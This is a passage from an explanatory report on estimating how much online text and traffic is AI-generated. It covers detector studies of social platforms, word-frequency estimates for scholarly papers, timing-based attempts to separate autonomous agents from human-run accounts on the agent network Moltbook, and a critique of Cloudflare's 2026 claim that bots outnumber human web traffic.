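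The highest peak is the most doubtful, because the detector was already flagging comments in r/teenagers before ChatGPT existed. The researchers read some of these comments, found repetitive text without punctuation, and suggested that early text generators had produced it. Teenagers could just as well have typed it themselves, since repetitive text is predictable whoever writes it.

The study also found that in a typical month, at most about 2% of users had posted any flagged comments, and that flagged comments made up 10% to 40% of what those users wrote. A small group may rely heavily on chatbots, but a single false positive among five comments would also make someone appear to use AI for 20% of their writing.

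*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) tested Fast-DetectGPT on text from four language models and found that it did not reliably detect AI-written comments and missed those from most modern models. The test included comments as short as 200 characters, so the longer ones that La Cava and colleagues used may have been easier to classify. Even so, the levelling-off they saw after 2023 could be partly due to the detector missing text from newer models.

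The same study found that Reddit text from 2024–25 got almost the same scores as text from 2021–22, but the detector is too weak for this to be good evidence that little had changed. In communities where people ask for information, the share of sampled posts long enough to score also grew from 54% to 75%, so even a perfect detector would have measured a different part of Reddit in each period.

### Estimates from 2026

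More recent figures for several platforms come from the detection company Pangram. Spero (2026), in *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn*, used scans from people who had installed Pangram's browser extension and agreed to share their results. The table gives the shares of posts that Pangram classed as fully AI-generated between April and June 2026, as reported by The Decoder.

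| Platform | 50–250 words | Over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

Pangram classed 98% of Reddit replies as human-written, which fits the low share of AI-written text that Sun and colleagues found in comments two years earlier. These findings don't apply to the longer posts that start discussions, because a count of comments leaves them out.

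The Medium figures are lower than the 37% from 2024, but they don't show that AI writing declined there, because the two studies measured different things. Sun and colleagues trained their detector to flag polished human posts as well as AI-written ones. They also counted posts that people had published, while Pangram counted posts that its users saw. In the 2024 data, flagged Medium posts received an average of 69 likes and other posts 128, so AI posts probably make up a smaller share of what people read than of what is published.

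For LinkedIn, Cui's 42% is close to Pangram's figure for long posts, but it comes from the same kind of sample. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) scored both recent and old posts in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*. Their detector labeled 23.2% of nearly a million posts from June 2025 to February 2026 "AI-generated", but it also gave that label to 6.6% of posts from 2012 to 2022. Correcting for these false positives puts the AI-generated share of the recent posts at about 18% if the detector catches all AI-generated posts and 26% if it catches 70%.

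Even this sample favours popular LinkedIn posts, because it includes posts that the sampled users had commented on or reacted to. Language may also distort the comparison between countries. Authors in Brazil had the highest average AI score, 0.589 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their English posts averaged 0.483, slightly below the American average.

Estimates for the whole web disagree even more. Visokay and colleagues estimated that 24% of pages had AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, and 33% of English-language pages. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study of English-language pages (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), found signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing on 10% of pages collected in July 2026. Pew's figure for five years earlier was about 2%, according to Fortune (2026), and most of that must be error. If both teams were counting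 the same thing, Pew's detector would have to miss roughly 70% of AI pages. More likely, the teams differ partly over how much editing counts.

### Counting words instead of judging texts

Researchers can also estimate the share of AI-assisted texts in a large collection without deciding which texts they are. Suppose a word appears in a share h of texts written without AI and a share a of texts written with it. If the share of AI-assisted texts is α, the word will appear in this share of all texts:

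f = (1 − α)h + αa

Solving for α gives:

α = (f − h) / (a − h)

If "crucial" appears in 10% of ordinary papers, 40% of AI-assisted papers and 13% of all papers, then 10% of papers are AI-assisted. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction again, with the word used as a very weak detector. Its sensitivity, a, is 40%, and its false positive rate, h, is 10%.

An estimate based on a single word is unreliable, so Liang and colleagues (2024) used many words and looked for the value of α, the share of AI-modified text, that best explained the words' frequencies. They estimated that language models had substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the text in peer reviews for AI conferences after ChatGPT's release, according to *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026).

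*Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (Gray, 2025) used a simpler version that doesn't require knowing a. The share of papers containing "additionally" never grew by more than 9% in a year between 2016 and 2022, but it grew by 20% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. For groups of such marker words, Gray projected the fastest earlier growth forward to 2024 and counted the papers above that projection. About 731,000 more papers than projected contained at least two of eight marker words, equal to 12.2% of all papers published that year. For two or more of the words "red", "blue" and "yellow", which there is no reason to think chatbots overuse, the difference was −0.1%.

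If the projection is right, this surplus is lower than the true share, because some AI-assisted papers don't contain the words and others would have contained them anyway. The surplus also depends heavily on which part of the paper is searched. The same eight words gave 12.2% in full papers but 1.4% in titles and abstracts, which are so short that they rarely contain two of the words. Other combinations gave between 2.4% and 11.6% for full papers.

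Gray surveyed other studies and found a similar spread. Estimates for 2024 were 7% to 9% for journals in the Nature group, at least 13.5% for biomedical abstracts and up to 22% for computer science preprints. Much of this spread probably reflects real differences between fields. Gray concludes that around 10% of all papers, perhaps slightly more, showed signs of AI involvement.

Methods that estimate the share of AI text in a whole collection need a baseline from human-written text, just as detectors do. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) applied the method of Liang and colleagues to papers written before language models were in use. The method wrongly attributed 13.1% of review papers and 1.9% of other papers to AI. An uncorrected comparison would therefore have shown far more AI use in review papers even if nobody had used AI. Pangram's detector produced no false positives on the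 same papers.

The baseline also goes out of date. After researchers publicised words typical of chatbots in the spring of 2024, writers began to avoid several of them, which lowers a. People may also adopt chatbot vocabulary in their own writing, which raises h. On social media, the method could at least use comments that are too short for text detectors, because a million of them contain plenty of words in total.

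### AI text and AI actors

Every method in this section counts texts that a language model has influenced, but there is no agreed threshold for how much influence should count. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) limits "LLM-generated text" to what a model produces from an ordinary prompt and treats edited or mixed text as a further problem. Detectors differ widely on mixed text. Visokay and colleagues tested two of them on 258 texts that people had written with a language model, and one flagged 94% and the other 34%.

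Even a stricter definition wouldn't show whether a person or an agent posted the text. Someone who writes an argument in poor English and has a chatbot polish it may publish much the same text as an agent that found the discussion, wrote a reply and posted it unattended. If 1,200 of 100,000 comments are AI-written, they could come from 1,200 people who each had a chatbot polish one comment, or from a single agent.

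The number of agents could also be higher than the number of flagged texts, because some agents may only vote, follow accounts or send private messages. Others may write comments too short to score or copy sentences that people wrote. The share of AI-written text is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of accounts that agents run.

In the LinkedIn data, the fifth of authors with the highest AI scores posted only about a third more often than the fifth with the lowest. That looks more like people using a chatbot than software running unattended, although an operator could easily limit an agent to the same pace.

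On r/changemyview, the share of text flagged as AI-written stayed below 1.3% in every month that La Cava and colleagues studied, including the first two months of the Zurich experiment. That share could have been the same whether one team was running 34 accounts there or a few dozen members were using AI to polish their own comments.

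## Moltbook: a network for AI agents where humans were the impostors

Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. It works like Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic communities, but only agents may take part, while people watch. Some people broke this rule by posing as agents, so researchers could not count agents simply by counting accounts. They had to detect the humans, whereas on other platforms they look for software that passes as a person.

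The agents typically run on OpenClaw, free software that keeps a language model working in the background on its owner's computer. The owner writes files that set the agent's personality and interests, and installs instructions from Moltbook. The agent visits the site periodically, reads the feed and decides whether to post or comment. In its first days, though, the site had no way to check whether a post came from an agent, a simple script or a person.

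Within days, agents seemed to be founding a religion, discussing their own consciousness and declaring hostility to humanity, and the posts drew worldwide press coverage. By 2 February the site reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026). Two days earlier, the security company Wiz had found that Moltbook's database was open to the public, and the site closed it within hours. Outsiders hardly ever see a platform's own record of who owns its accounts, but Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that this database listed only about 17,000 human owners for the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 agents per owner.

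### One site, six counts

Later studies collected posts and comments through the site's public interface. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (Ayan, 2026) found 175,036 accounts in data up to 29 March. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found 184,909 accounts that had posted or commented by 6 October. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) covered the first 14 days and tried to work out which accounts were acting on their own.

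| Count | Number | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 1.5 million | How many agents has anyone signed up? |
| Owners in the database | About 17,000 | How many owners did the site have on record at the end of January? |
| Accounts that ever posted or commented | 175,036 by March, 184,909 by October | How many accounts has anyone used? |
| Accounts in Li's dataset | 55,932 | How many active accounts did one researcher find in the first 14 days? |
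| Accounts in that dataset with at least five posts | 9,838 | How many have enough posts for an analysis of their timing? |
| Those that posted at regular intervals | 1,510 | How many seem to follow a schedule? |

None of these figures is the number of autonomous agents. The public counter showed about eight times as many accounts as ever did anything visible. Even the 184,909 is a running total that includes accounts abandoned long ago. According to De Marzo and colleagues, the number of accounts active each week peaked near 124,000 and then fell to less than a tenth of that.

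Some of the active accounts may not have used a language model. Ayan found that 62.8% of posts were token operations, mostly one-line commands that create units of a cryptocurrency. An AI agent can post these commands if its owner tells it to, but so can a very simple script. Only about 62,000 accounts ever wrote a post in ordinary language.

Most registered agents never posted, so the average of 88 agents per owner can mislead. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) found only 6,159 accounts that had posted or commented by late morning on 31 January. Wiz reported the open database that evening. The site was growing quickly, but it may still have had more owners than active accounts that day.

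*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) examined the X accounts that owners had linked to their agents. By early March there were 106,916, and all but eight had exactly one agent. One person can open many X accounts, so the study goes too far in concluding that nobody was running many agents at once. At least half of the linked accounts had no followers, and 71% had neither a profile picture nor a description. Li found that 31% of the accounts in an early version of the dataset belonged to groups with nearly identical names, including 167 variations on "coalition_node".

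The number of operators is therefore still unknown. The figure of 17,000 was soon out of date, and 106,916 is probably too high for the accounts it covers.

### Telling agents from people by their timing

Li's method relies on OpenClaw's "heartbeat", a timer that wakes the agent periodically. Moltbook initially instructed agents to check the site at intervals of four hours or more. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly regular intervals, while posts prompted by its owner will come at irregular times.

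For each account with at least five posts, the study measured the time between consecutive posts. It dropped gaps of under a second, which probably came from duplicates, and ignored comments, because agents often comment in response to others. It then divided the standard deviation of the gaps by their mean to get the coefficient of variation, which is 0 if all the gaps are equal and about 1 if the posts come at random moments.

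Two invented accounts, each with five posts in 16 hours, show how this works.

| Account | Gaps in hours | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 5, 3, 4 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 13 | 4 | 5.20 | 1.30 |

For account B, the gaps differ from the mean by −3, −3, −3 and 9 hours. The squares of these differences average 27, the square root of 27 is 5.20, and dividing by 4 gives 1.30.

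Li treated a coefficient below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and one above 1 as a sign of human influence, so account A would count as autonomous and account B as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts, 15.3% were below 0.5 and 54.8% were above 1. Li left the 29.9% in between unclassified.

These percentages leave out the 82% of accounts that had posted fewer than five times. Regular accounts make up 2.7% of all 55,932 accounts, and irregular ones 9.6%. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026), a security study of the site, omits the five-post minimum when it cites the paper as estimating that a majority of active accounts may involve human influence.

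### Agents can be irregular too

The heartbeat determines when an agent wakes up, but the agent then decides whether to post. Suppose it posts at a random share s of its wake-ups. The coefficient for its posts will then be about:

√(1 − s)

An agent that posts at a quarter of its wake-ups scores 0.87. It would have to post at more than three quarters of them to count as autonomous.

Missing data has the same effect. Li describes the dataset's 226,938 posts as complete, but *Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) puts the site's total at about 717,541 by around 8 February, two days before the dataset ends. An agent that posted exactly every four hours would score 0.82 if the dataset included a random third of its posts. But the missing posts may not be random, and many may be token commands.

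A change of schedule, unlike either of these effects, can raise the coefficient above 1. *Form Without Function* compared archived copies of Moltbook's instructions and found that on 5 February the interval between visits changed from four hours to 30 minutes. An agent that posted at every visit for two days before the change and two days after it would have 12 gaps of four hours and 96 gaps of half an hour, which gives a coefficient of 1.24. The method would class this agent as human-influenced even if its owner had never intervened. The schedule change might also help explain why the share of regular accounts fell when Li extended the data from 5 to 10 February.

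Very busy accounts can act at irregular intervals and still be obviously automated. *Form Without Function* examined the 100 accounts with the most posts and comments combined among those still running in early March. All but one had a coefficient above 0.7, yet their median gaps were under four minutes. The busiest account performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds.

Regular timing doesn't prove autonomy either. An owner can write a message and have a script post it every four hours, or tell an agent exactly what to promote and then leave it alone.

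Li also checked whether timing agreed with other signs of human involvement. The study scored posts for promotional language, signs of a finished assignment and exaggerated talk about being an AI. It also sorted the owners' X accounts by follower count and type of username. Both measures had almost no association with timing, each scoring 0.04 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

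The paper takes this to mean that timing, content and ownership capture separate aspects of human involvement. That is possible, because the content markers were crude, but the same result would appear if irregular timing had little to do with human involvement. The paper acknowledges that its main validation must therefore come from a shutdown of the site.

### The shutdown as a test

Moltbook went offline after the security breach and came back on 3 February. It had reset every agent's login key, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and concludes that human-operated agents returned first.

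The shutdown could have produced this result without any human prompting. If an agent posted every four hours for three days on either side of a 44-hour shutdown, that one gap would raise its coefficient from 0 to about 1.3. The only filter the paper describes removes gaps of under a second, so it probably left this one in. Accounts that came back within six hours would often have posted before the shutdown, so their histories would contain the gap. The tens of thousands of accounts that first posted later have no such gap, which lowers the overall share of irregular accounts.

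The paper also gives conflicting accounts of which agents returned first after the restart: human-operated agents in one passage, and scheduled agents, because they needed no reconnecting, in another. The second claim is meant to explain why 47.9% of accounts had regular timing between 3 and 6 February. If the reset did cut off every agent, activity in the first few hours mainly reflects which owners were paying attention.

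Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. The 36.9% does not match the 54.8% of accounts that the paper classes as irregular elsewhere. The stated start and end of the shutdown, 17:35 UTC on 31 January and 13:25 UTC on 3 February, are 68 hours apart. The paper's introduction gives the start as 1 February, which would fit a 44-hour shutdown and explain why 10a Labs recorded posts at 20:51 UTC on 31 January. But *Form Without Function* shows a spike in activity on 2 February, when the site was supposedly offline, and Li's own data include 101 comments from that day. Li reports working under extreme time pressure and says that errors may remain.

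The shutdown therefore does little to support the labels. The safest reading is that 15.3% of the accounts with at least five posts appeared to follow a schedule and 54.8% did not. Li had no accounts known to be prompted by a human or left to run alone, so Li couldn't measure the method's sensitivity or specificity. Without those, the Rogan–Gladen correction can't be applied to the results.

### Individual cases of people behind the posts

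Individual cases provide better evidence that people were behind some of the most famous posts. Li cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, who traced several viral screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist on Moltbook.

The study's search for the origins of these stories is less convincing. It looked for the first account to post about each of six themes, such as AI consciousness or the lobster-themed religion "Crustafarianism", and found that none of these accounts had clearly regular timing. But it could classify the timing of only four of them. If 15.3% of accounts are regular, a random sample of four would include no regular accounts about half the time.

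The study has stronger evidence of coordination among commenters. Four accounts wrote 131,399 of the 405,707 comments in the first part of the dataset (32%), nearly all on 5 February. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. This suggests one operator ran all four with a script, although their wording varied more than that of other accounts.

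The 32% is a share of the comments that Li had collected. The paper reports 3.86 million comments on the whole site by 10 February, and the 131,399 would be 3.4% of those. Ayan counts 4.4 million on 5 February alone, which would make the share even smaller, unless the four accounts also wrote many comments that are missing from the dataset. In either case, four accounts, probably run by a single operator, could noticeably change any statistic based on comments. De Marzo and colleagues found that spam floods on 0.8% of posts made up about half of all the comments they had stored, and they excluded those posts from their analysis.

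### Why later studies leave the question open

Several later studies do not attempt to separate autonomous accounts from human-directed ones. *Behind the Prompt* gives the most general reason. For any post that an agent might write on its own, its owner could have given it a private instruction that led to the same post at the same time. An outside observer therefore can't tell which happened from the text, timing or votes. The paper gives one partial exception. If an agent responds to a news event faster than a person could have written an instruction, it probably acted alone, but a slower response is consistent with either explanation.

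By this argument, no one can be certain about a single post, but researchers could still estimate the overall share, as they can with AI-written text. They would need a sample of Moltbook posts for which the agents' owners had recorded their instructions. According to the study, a platform could partly solve the problem by disclosing those instructions.

Ayan divides accounts into autonomous, human-directed and human-operated. The site did not check which kind each account was, and it is impossible to tell from the data. The first two are hard to separate even in principle. 10a Labs points out that owners write the files that determine an agent's beliefs, topics and posting rules, and that some owners leave much more to the agent than others. An owner who writes "be curious about philosophy" in January has influenced every post the agent makes in March, but most people would still call those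 posts the agent's own.

De Marzo and colleagues agree that nobody can fully verify autonomy, but argue that the volume of activity makes it implausible that people controlled each interaction by hand. Their argument is convincing for the more than four million posts and 19 million comments, but much less convincing for the number of accounts, because a few accounts produced much of the volume. In Ayan's data, the median account posted three times and 29% posted only once. A person could easily have written three posts by hand, so most of the posts could be automated even if people operated many of the accounts.

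Other researchers have narrowed their claims instead. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) says that one person may control several agents and that people may imitate agents, so its results describe the site rather than independent agents. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) does not check that its accounts are non-human and limits its findings to text that looks agent-like. *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026), a study of online markets, borrows the idea of measuring how regular an account's timing is, but treats regularity only as "automation-consistent behavior".

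### What the site did about verification

In early February, Moltbook began requiring agents to solve a puzzle before posting, but people could solve it too, according to 10a Labs. From 25 February, accounts also had to solve a mathematical puzzle before a new post became publicly visible. *Form Without Function* compared the week before this change with the week after. The share of posts marked as verified fell from 60% to 28%, and most of the rest were left pending. Daily posts more than doubled, and the share flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%. Moltbook relaxed its rules on following other accounts in the same update, so the puzzle may not have caused the increase, but it didn't stop the spam.

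A limit on new accounts worked much better. On 8 February, Moltbook restricted accounts in their first 24 hours to three posts and 20 comments, and the average number of first-day actions fell by 88%. The limit reduced how much a new account could do, but it didn't identify who or what was running the account.

Real agents can also fail the puzzles. The well-known account eudaemon_0 averaged a comment every two and a half minutes over eleven days, and nearly half of its comments came less than five seconds after the previous one. Moltbook later suspended it for failing an AI-verification challenge and then reinstated it, according to *Autoreflection* (2026).

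An ordinary CAPTCHA relies on a task that people can do and software can't. The reverse test has a basic weakness, because a person can have a language model solve the puzzle and then post whatever they like. A strict time limit would keep out people who work entirely by hand, but not people with software. In October 2026, De Marzo and colleagues wrote that Moltbook still had no way to stop people from intervening directly. An identity scheme that tied every agent to its operator would show who was responsible for an account, but not whether the operator or the agent had decided what to post.

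## The 2026 claim that bots outnumber humans on the web

On 3 June 2026, Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote on X that "bots have now passed human traffic online for the first time". He had expected this in 2027 and said it came early because of the growth of "agentic traffic". Tom's Hardware's *Bots have now passed human traffic online* (2026) reported that Cloudflare attributed 57.5% of requests to bots and 42.5% to people on Radar, its public statistics site.

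The 57.5% bot share covers only requests for web pages on Cloudflare's network. Bots made about 35% of all requests there. Cloudflare's earlier data show that bots also made most page requests in January 2025, so June 2026 was not the first time. AI agents make up too little of the traffic to explain the bot majority.

### From a request to a percentage

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors. When a browser or other program requests a page, an image or data from one of these websites, Cloudflare receives the request first and answers it, passes it on or blocks it. The network handled an average of 81 million requests a second in 2025, according to Cloudflare (2025). Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear write in a post on the company's blog, *Content Independence Day, one year on*, that more than 20% of the web sits behind the network.

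Cloudflare gives each request a bot score from 1, meaning it is nearly certain that software sent the request, to 99, meaning it is nearly certain that a person did. In the full version, described in Cloudflare's *Bot scores*, simple checks compare the request with known fingerprints of automated software, and a clear match gets a 1. A machine-learning model produces most of the other scores from the request's headers, the session and browser signals. A hidden script looks for browsers that run without a visible window, and a cookie links one visitor's requests so that the score can reflect a pattern. Websites on cheaper plans don't get all of these checks, so the scores may not be equally accurate on every site.

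Radar counts traffic scored from 1 to 29 as automated and traffic scored from 30 to 99 as human, according to Cloudflare's *Bot classes*. A search engine's crawler that identifies itself therefore counts the same as a price scraper or an AI agent.

The documentation gives no sensitivity or specificity for the threshold of 30. Researchers have tested Cloudflare's detection with their own browsing agents, as the next section describes, but nobody outside the company can measure its errors on ordinary traffic. These errors matter less for a share as large as 57.5% than they did for Twitter bots. If the true share were only 50%, Cloudflare would have to wrongly flag 15% of human requests to get 57.5%, even if it missed no bots, and more than 15% if it missed some.

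Small changes over time are much less certain. Cloudflare now retrains its model frequently and warns customers that scores can shift. On 24 September 2026, the bot share of all requests rose by about two percentage points and stayed there for the rest of the month. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which tracks Radar's data, found the increase on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore. TechnologyChecker suspects that Cloudflare changed what it classifies as automated. Relabelling about 3% of the requests that had counted as human would have been enough to cause the increase.

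### Web pages and all requests

On 20 May, two weeks before Prince's post, Cloudflare (2026) added a filter to Radar's chart of bots and humans. It restricts the chart to one type of content, such as images or HTML, the format of web pages. The 57.5% figure is the bot share for HTML. Without the filter, the bot share was 34.8% in June, according to TechnologyChecker.

The two figures differ because people's browsers fetch more than the page itself. When a person opens a news article, the browser requests one HTML page and then perhaps dozens of images, scripts and fonts. A crawler that wants only the text can skip all of those. Suppose bots request 575 pages and people request 425. Bots will make 35% of all requests if each human page view generates about two and a half times as many requests as each bot page view. (Apps and other programs also exchange data without loading any page, so the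 real ratio may be different.)

The HTML share is a reasonable estimate of the share of page loads that are automated, and the share of all requests is closer to a measure of the work that servers do. Neither measures the share of visitors that are bots. Botcrawl objects that neither figure covers the wider web, because Radar measures only the traffic that passes through Cloudflare. Website owners often choose Cloudflare for protection from bots, so its customers may attract more bots than other sites do.

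Both figures also include failed requests. In the second quarter of 2026, 36% of requests from known crawlers got an error, up from 10% a year earlier, usually because the site had refused them or the page didn't exist. Error pages are often HTML too, so many of the page requests in the 57.5% may have returned an error instead of the requested page.

Radar's charts are labelled with what they measure, but later claims left that qualification out. In July, Weiss and colleagues wrote that more than half of traffic "on the Internet" was non-human. Prince said the same of "the traffic flowing across Cloudflare's network" on Cloudflare's next earnings call, according to the transcript in StatementDog's *Cloudflare, Inc. (NET) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Radar's figure for all requests in that quarter was 33.2%.

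In *Bot traffic surpasses human traffic* (2026), FlowingData compared the new bot majority with a 30% share from nine months earlier and asked whether 90% would come next. Most of the apparent jump comes from a change of denominator, because the majority is a share of HTML requests and the 30% is a share of all requests. Bots' share of all requests rose from 30.1% in the third quarter of 2025 to 35.5% in the third quarter of 2026. It was 36.2% in September and 39.6% in the last week of that month, after the unexplained step. If it keeps rising by 5.4 points a year, it will pass 50% in 2029. TechnologyChecker's autumn update covers only the share of all requests, so it doesn't show whether the HTML share stayed at its June level.

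Regional figures are easy to misread too. In June, the bot share of all requests ranged from 11.8% in Mexico to 76.6% in Singapore. Radar assigns each request to the country it comes from, and most bots run in data centres. Singapore's high share may therefore reflect its many data centres rather than heavier bot use by its residents.

### The majority was not new

In its review of 2025, Cloudflare sorted HTML requests into those from people, AI bots, Googlebot and all other bots. It kept Googlebot separate because Google uses it for both search and AI. In January 2025, the "other bots" alone made half of all HTML requests, seven percentage points more than people. They continued to make more requests than people until September.

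| Date | People | All bots | AI bots and Googlebot |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 43% | 57% | 7% |
| Early June 2025 | At most 37.5% | At least 62.5% | – |
| 2025 average | 43.5% | 56.5% | 8.7% |
| 2 December 2025 | 47% | 53% | 9% |
| Early June 2026 | 42.5% | 57.5% | – |

The split that Prince announced as a first is almost exactly the one from January 2025. Cloudflare may have sorted requests somewhat differently for its annual review than for the Radar chart, so a difference of a point or two means little. The averages for people and other bots come from PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. The limits for June 2025 follow from a 25-point gap between other bots and people.

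Bots' share rose by 4.5 points between December and June. Part of that rise could be noise. Radar's figure moved between about 56% and 62% during the week of Prince's post, according to TechSpot's *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet* (2026).

Others at Cloudflare had noticed the bot majority earlier. *The Great Divergence* (Weiss, 2026) reported in March that bots made 30.5% of all requests and over 50% of HTML requests, and it also called the HTML majority a first. That same month, Prince was still predicting the crossover for 2027. He told the earnings call that his team had surprised him with the news in May. A likely explanation is that his forecast was about all requests and his announcement was about HTML requests. According to Search Engine Land, he had long described the internet as "about 20% bot traffic", which is far below any of the HTML figures above.

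### Training crawlers, search crawlers and agents

Prince attributed the crossover to agentic traffic. Four kinds of AI-related software request web pages. Training crawlers collect text for building language models. Search crawlers build the index that a search engine or chatbot searches. User fetchers open a few pages when a chatbot needs them to answer someone's question. Some agents act on websites, for example by filling in a form or buying something.

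PPC Land reported that training crawlers made up 50.6% of total traffic and search crawlers 10.7%. These add up to 61.3%, more than the 57.4% it gave for all bots. The breakdown came from Loganix, a marketing company, and closely matches a different Radar chart, which shows the purposes of AI crawling. The percentages are therefore shares of AI crawler requests rather than total traffic. Weiss and colleagues give 52% for training in June and describe it as a share of crawler requests.

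| Purpose | Share of AI crawling, 25 May to 22 June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 52.3% | 47.6% |
| Mixed (such as Googlebot) | 34.2% | 38.9% |
| Search | 10.1% | 8.3% |
| User fetches | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| Undeclared | 0.8% | 1.6% |

The two columns are not fully comparable, because Cloudflare later relabelled some search crawling as training. For the same weeks in May and June, search is 4.9% in the revised data, compared with 10.1% before the revision.

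Training crawlers account for a much smaller share of requests. In 2025, AI bots and Googlebot together made 8.7% of HTML requests. If half of those were for training, training accounted for a little over 4%. Even if AI crawling had doubled by June 2026, training's share would be about 9%, far below 50.6%. Most automated page requests in 2025 came from other bots, including uptime monitors, scrapers, search-engine marketing tools and software that doesn't identify itself.

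User fetches are harder to measure because Cloudflare's charts disagree. In the table, user fetches make up 2.6% of AI crawling. But over the same four weeks, "AI assistants", which mostly fetch pages for users, made 9% of requests from verified bots (bots whose identity Cloudflare has confirmed), or about a quarter of requests from AI-related verified bots. The chart of purposes apparently leaves out many of these fetches.

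Claude-User, a bot that opens pages when someone asks Anthropic's chatbot Claude a question, probably accounts for much of the gap. It made 10.8% of verified-bot requests in June, up from less than 3.1% in May. TechnologyChecker thinks Cloudflare had only just begun to verify it. If so, the bot was already making requests before then, but the breakdown of verified bots didn't include them.

Even at the higher figure, agents don't account for bots' majority of requests. If assistants made 9% of all automated HTML requests, verified or not, they would account for about 5 of the 57.5 percentage points, and without them bots would still make 55% of the remaining requests. User fetches could explain a good part of the rise since December, but the published data don't show how many there were at either date.

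Agents that browse websites, fill in forms and carry out tasks are rarer still. Weiss puts them at 0.16% of verified bot traffic in early 2026. If the same share held for all automated page requests, these agents would make fewer than one in 1,000 of all page requests.

The true number could be higher, because an agent that operates an ordinary browser may score 30 or more, and Radar would then count it as a person. Such agents can't have helped push the bot share past 50%, since they are counted in the human share.

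Some news reports mislabeled all the bots as AI agents. SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026) attributed 57.4% of all web traffic to "agentic bots", which it described as the systems that search the web when people ask a chatbot a question. It also reported that Prince had called the data "a bit messy" in a second post.

### How many requests make a task

Even a correct share of requests is a poor measure of how much people use agents, because an agent can generate far more traffic per task than a person. Prince, making a different point, said that a person doing a task might visit five websites, while an agent "might go to 5,000".

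Suppose a person visits five sites per task, an agent visits 5,000, and people delegate one task in 1,000 to agents. People then make 4,995 visits for the other 999 tasks, while the agent makes 5,000 for its one. If each visit is one request, agents make about half of the requests, although people do 99.9% of the tasks.

In general, if people delegate a share d of their tasks, and an agent makes r times as many requests per task as a person, the agents' share of requests is:

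r × d / (r × d + 1 − d)

The result depends heavily on r, and Prince's 1,000 is an illustration, not a measurement. Sandi Besen, an AI researcher at IBM, says in IBM's *The web's top user?* (2026) that a research agent runs about 20 searches for one query. If each search led to one request, r would be only 4.

| Tasks delegated | Agents' share of requests if r = 4 | If r = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.04% | 9% |
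| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 4% | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 31% | 99% |

The same calculation works in reverse. If agents made 5% of requests, people would be delegating one task in 77 if r is 4, but only one in 19,000 if r is 1,000. Without knowing r, an overseer can't work out from Radar how many purchases or bookings agents make, and r probably differs between agents and changes with every new version.

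On the earnings call, Prince said non-human traffic could reach 1,000 times human traffic within five years, and admitted his earlier forecasts had all been wrong. His figures for sites per task imply that traffic would reach this ratio once people delegated half of their tasks to AI agents.

The number of human requests can also drop for reasons unrelated to bots. Rynne Whitnah, also of IBM, points out that Google keeps copies of some web pages and serves them to readers, so the original site doesn't record those visits. People who get their answer from a chatbot may not open a page. Weiss and colleagues report that human traffic fell by as much as 40% in some of the most heavily crawled categories of website. Overall, though, Cloudflare found that traffic excluding bots grew by 19% in 2025.

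### Thales and HUMAN Security

Two security companies publish rival figures. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Thales, a French technology group that owns the bot-detection firm Imperva, puts the bot share of traffic at 53% and says bots overtook humans in 2023. Thales counts traffic to the websites and apps it protects, including login pages, checkouts and the interfaces that programs use to exchange data. Attackers concentrate on these, so its figure is probably higher than the share for the whole web.

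Thales's 53% is close to Cloudflare's 57.5%, but the two figures are based on different requests to different sites. Thales's share could be lower than Cloudflare's share of HTML requests and higher than Cloudflare's share of all requests without any of the three being wrong.

HUMAN Security, which sells protection against bots and fraud, reported the largest increase, with traffic from agents that act on websites growing by 7,851% in a year, to about 80 times its earlier level. If agents had made 0.01% of requests before, they would make 0.8% afterwards. A second year of such growth, with all other traffic unchanged, would take them to 39%, but growth from a tiny base often slows.

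In HUMAN's own data, agents also make up a small share of AI-driven traffic. The company analysed more than a quadrillion interactions from 2025 on the sites and apps of about 1,200 customers, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026), a summary of HUMAN's report. Agents accounted for 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in December. Because AI-driven traffic nearly tripled during the year, agents must have started at roughly 0.06% of it. Training crawlers made up about 68% of AI-driven traffic over the year, and scrapers that collect data for immediate use made up most of the rest.

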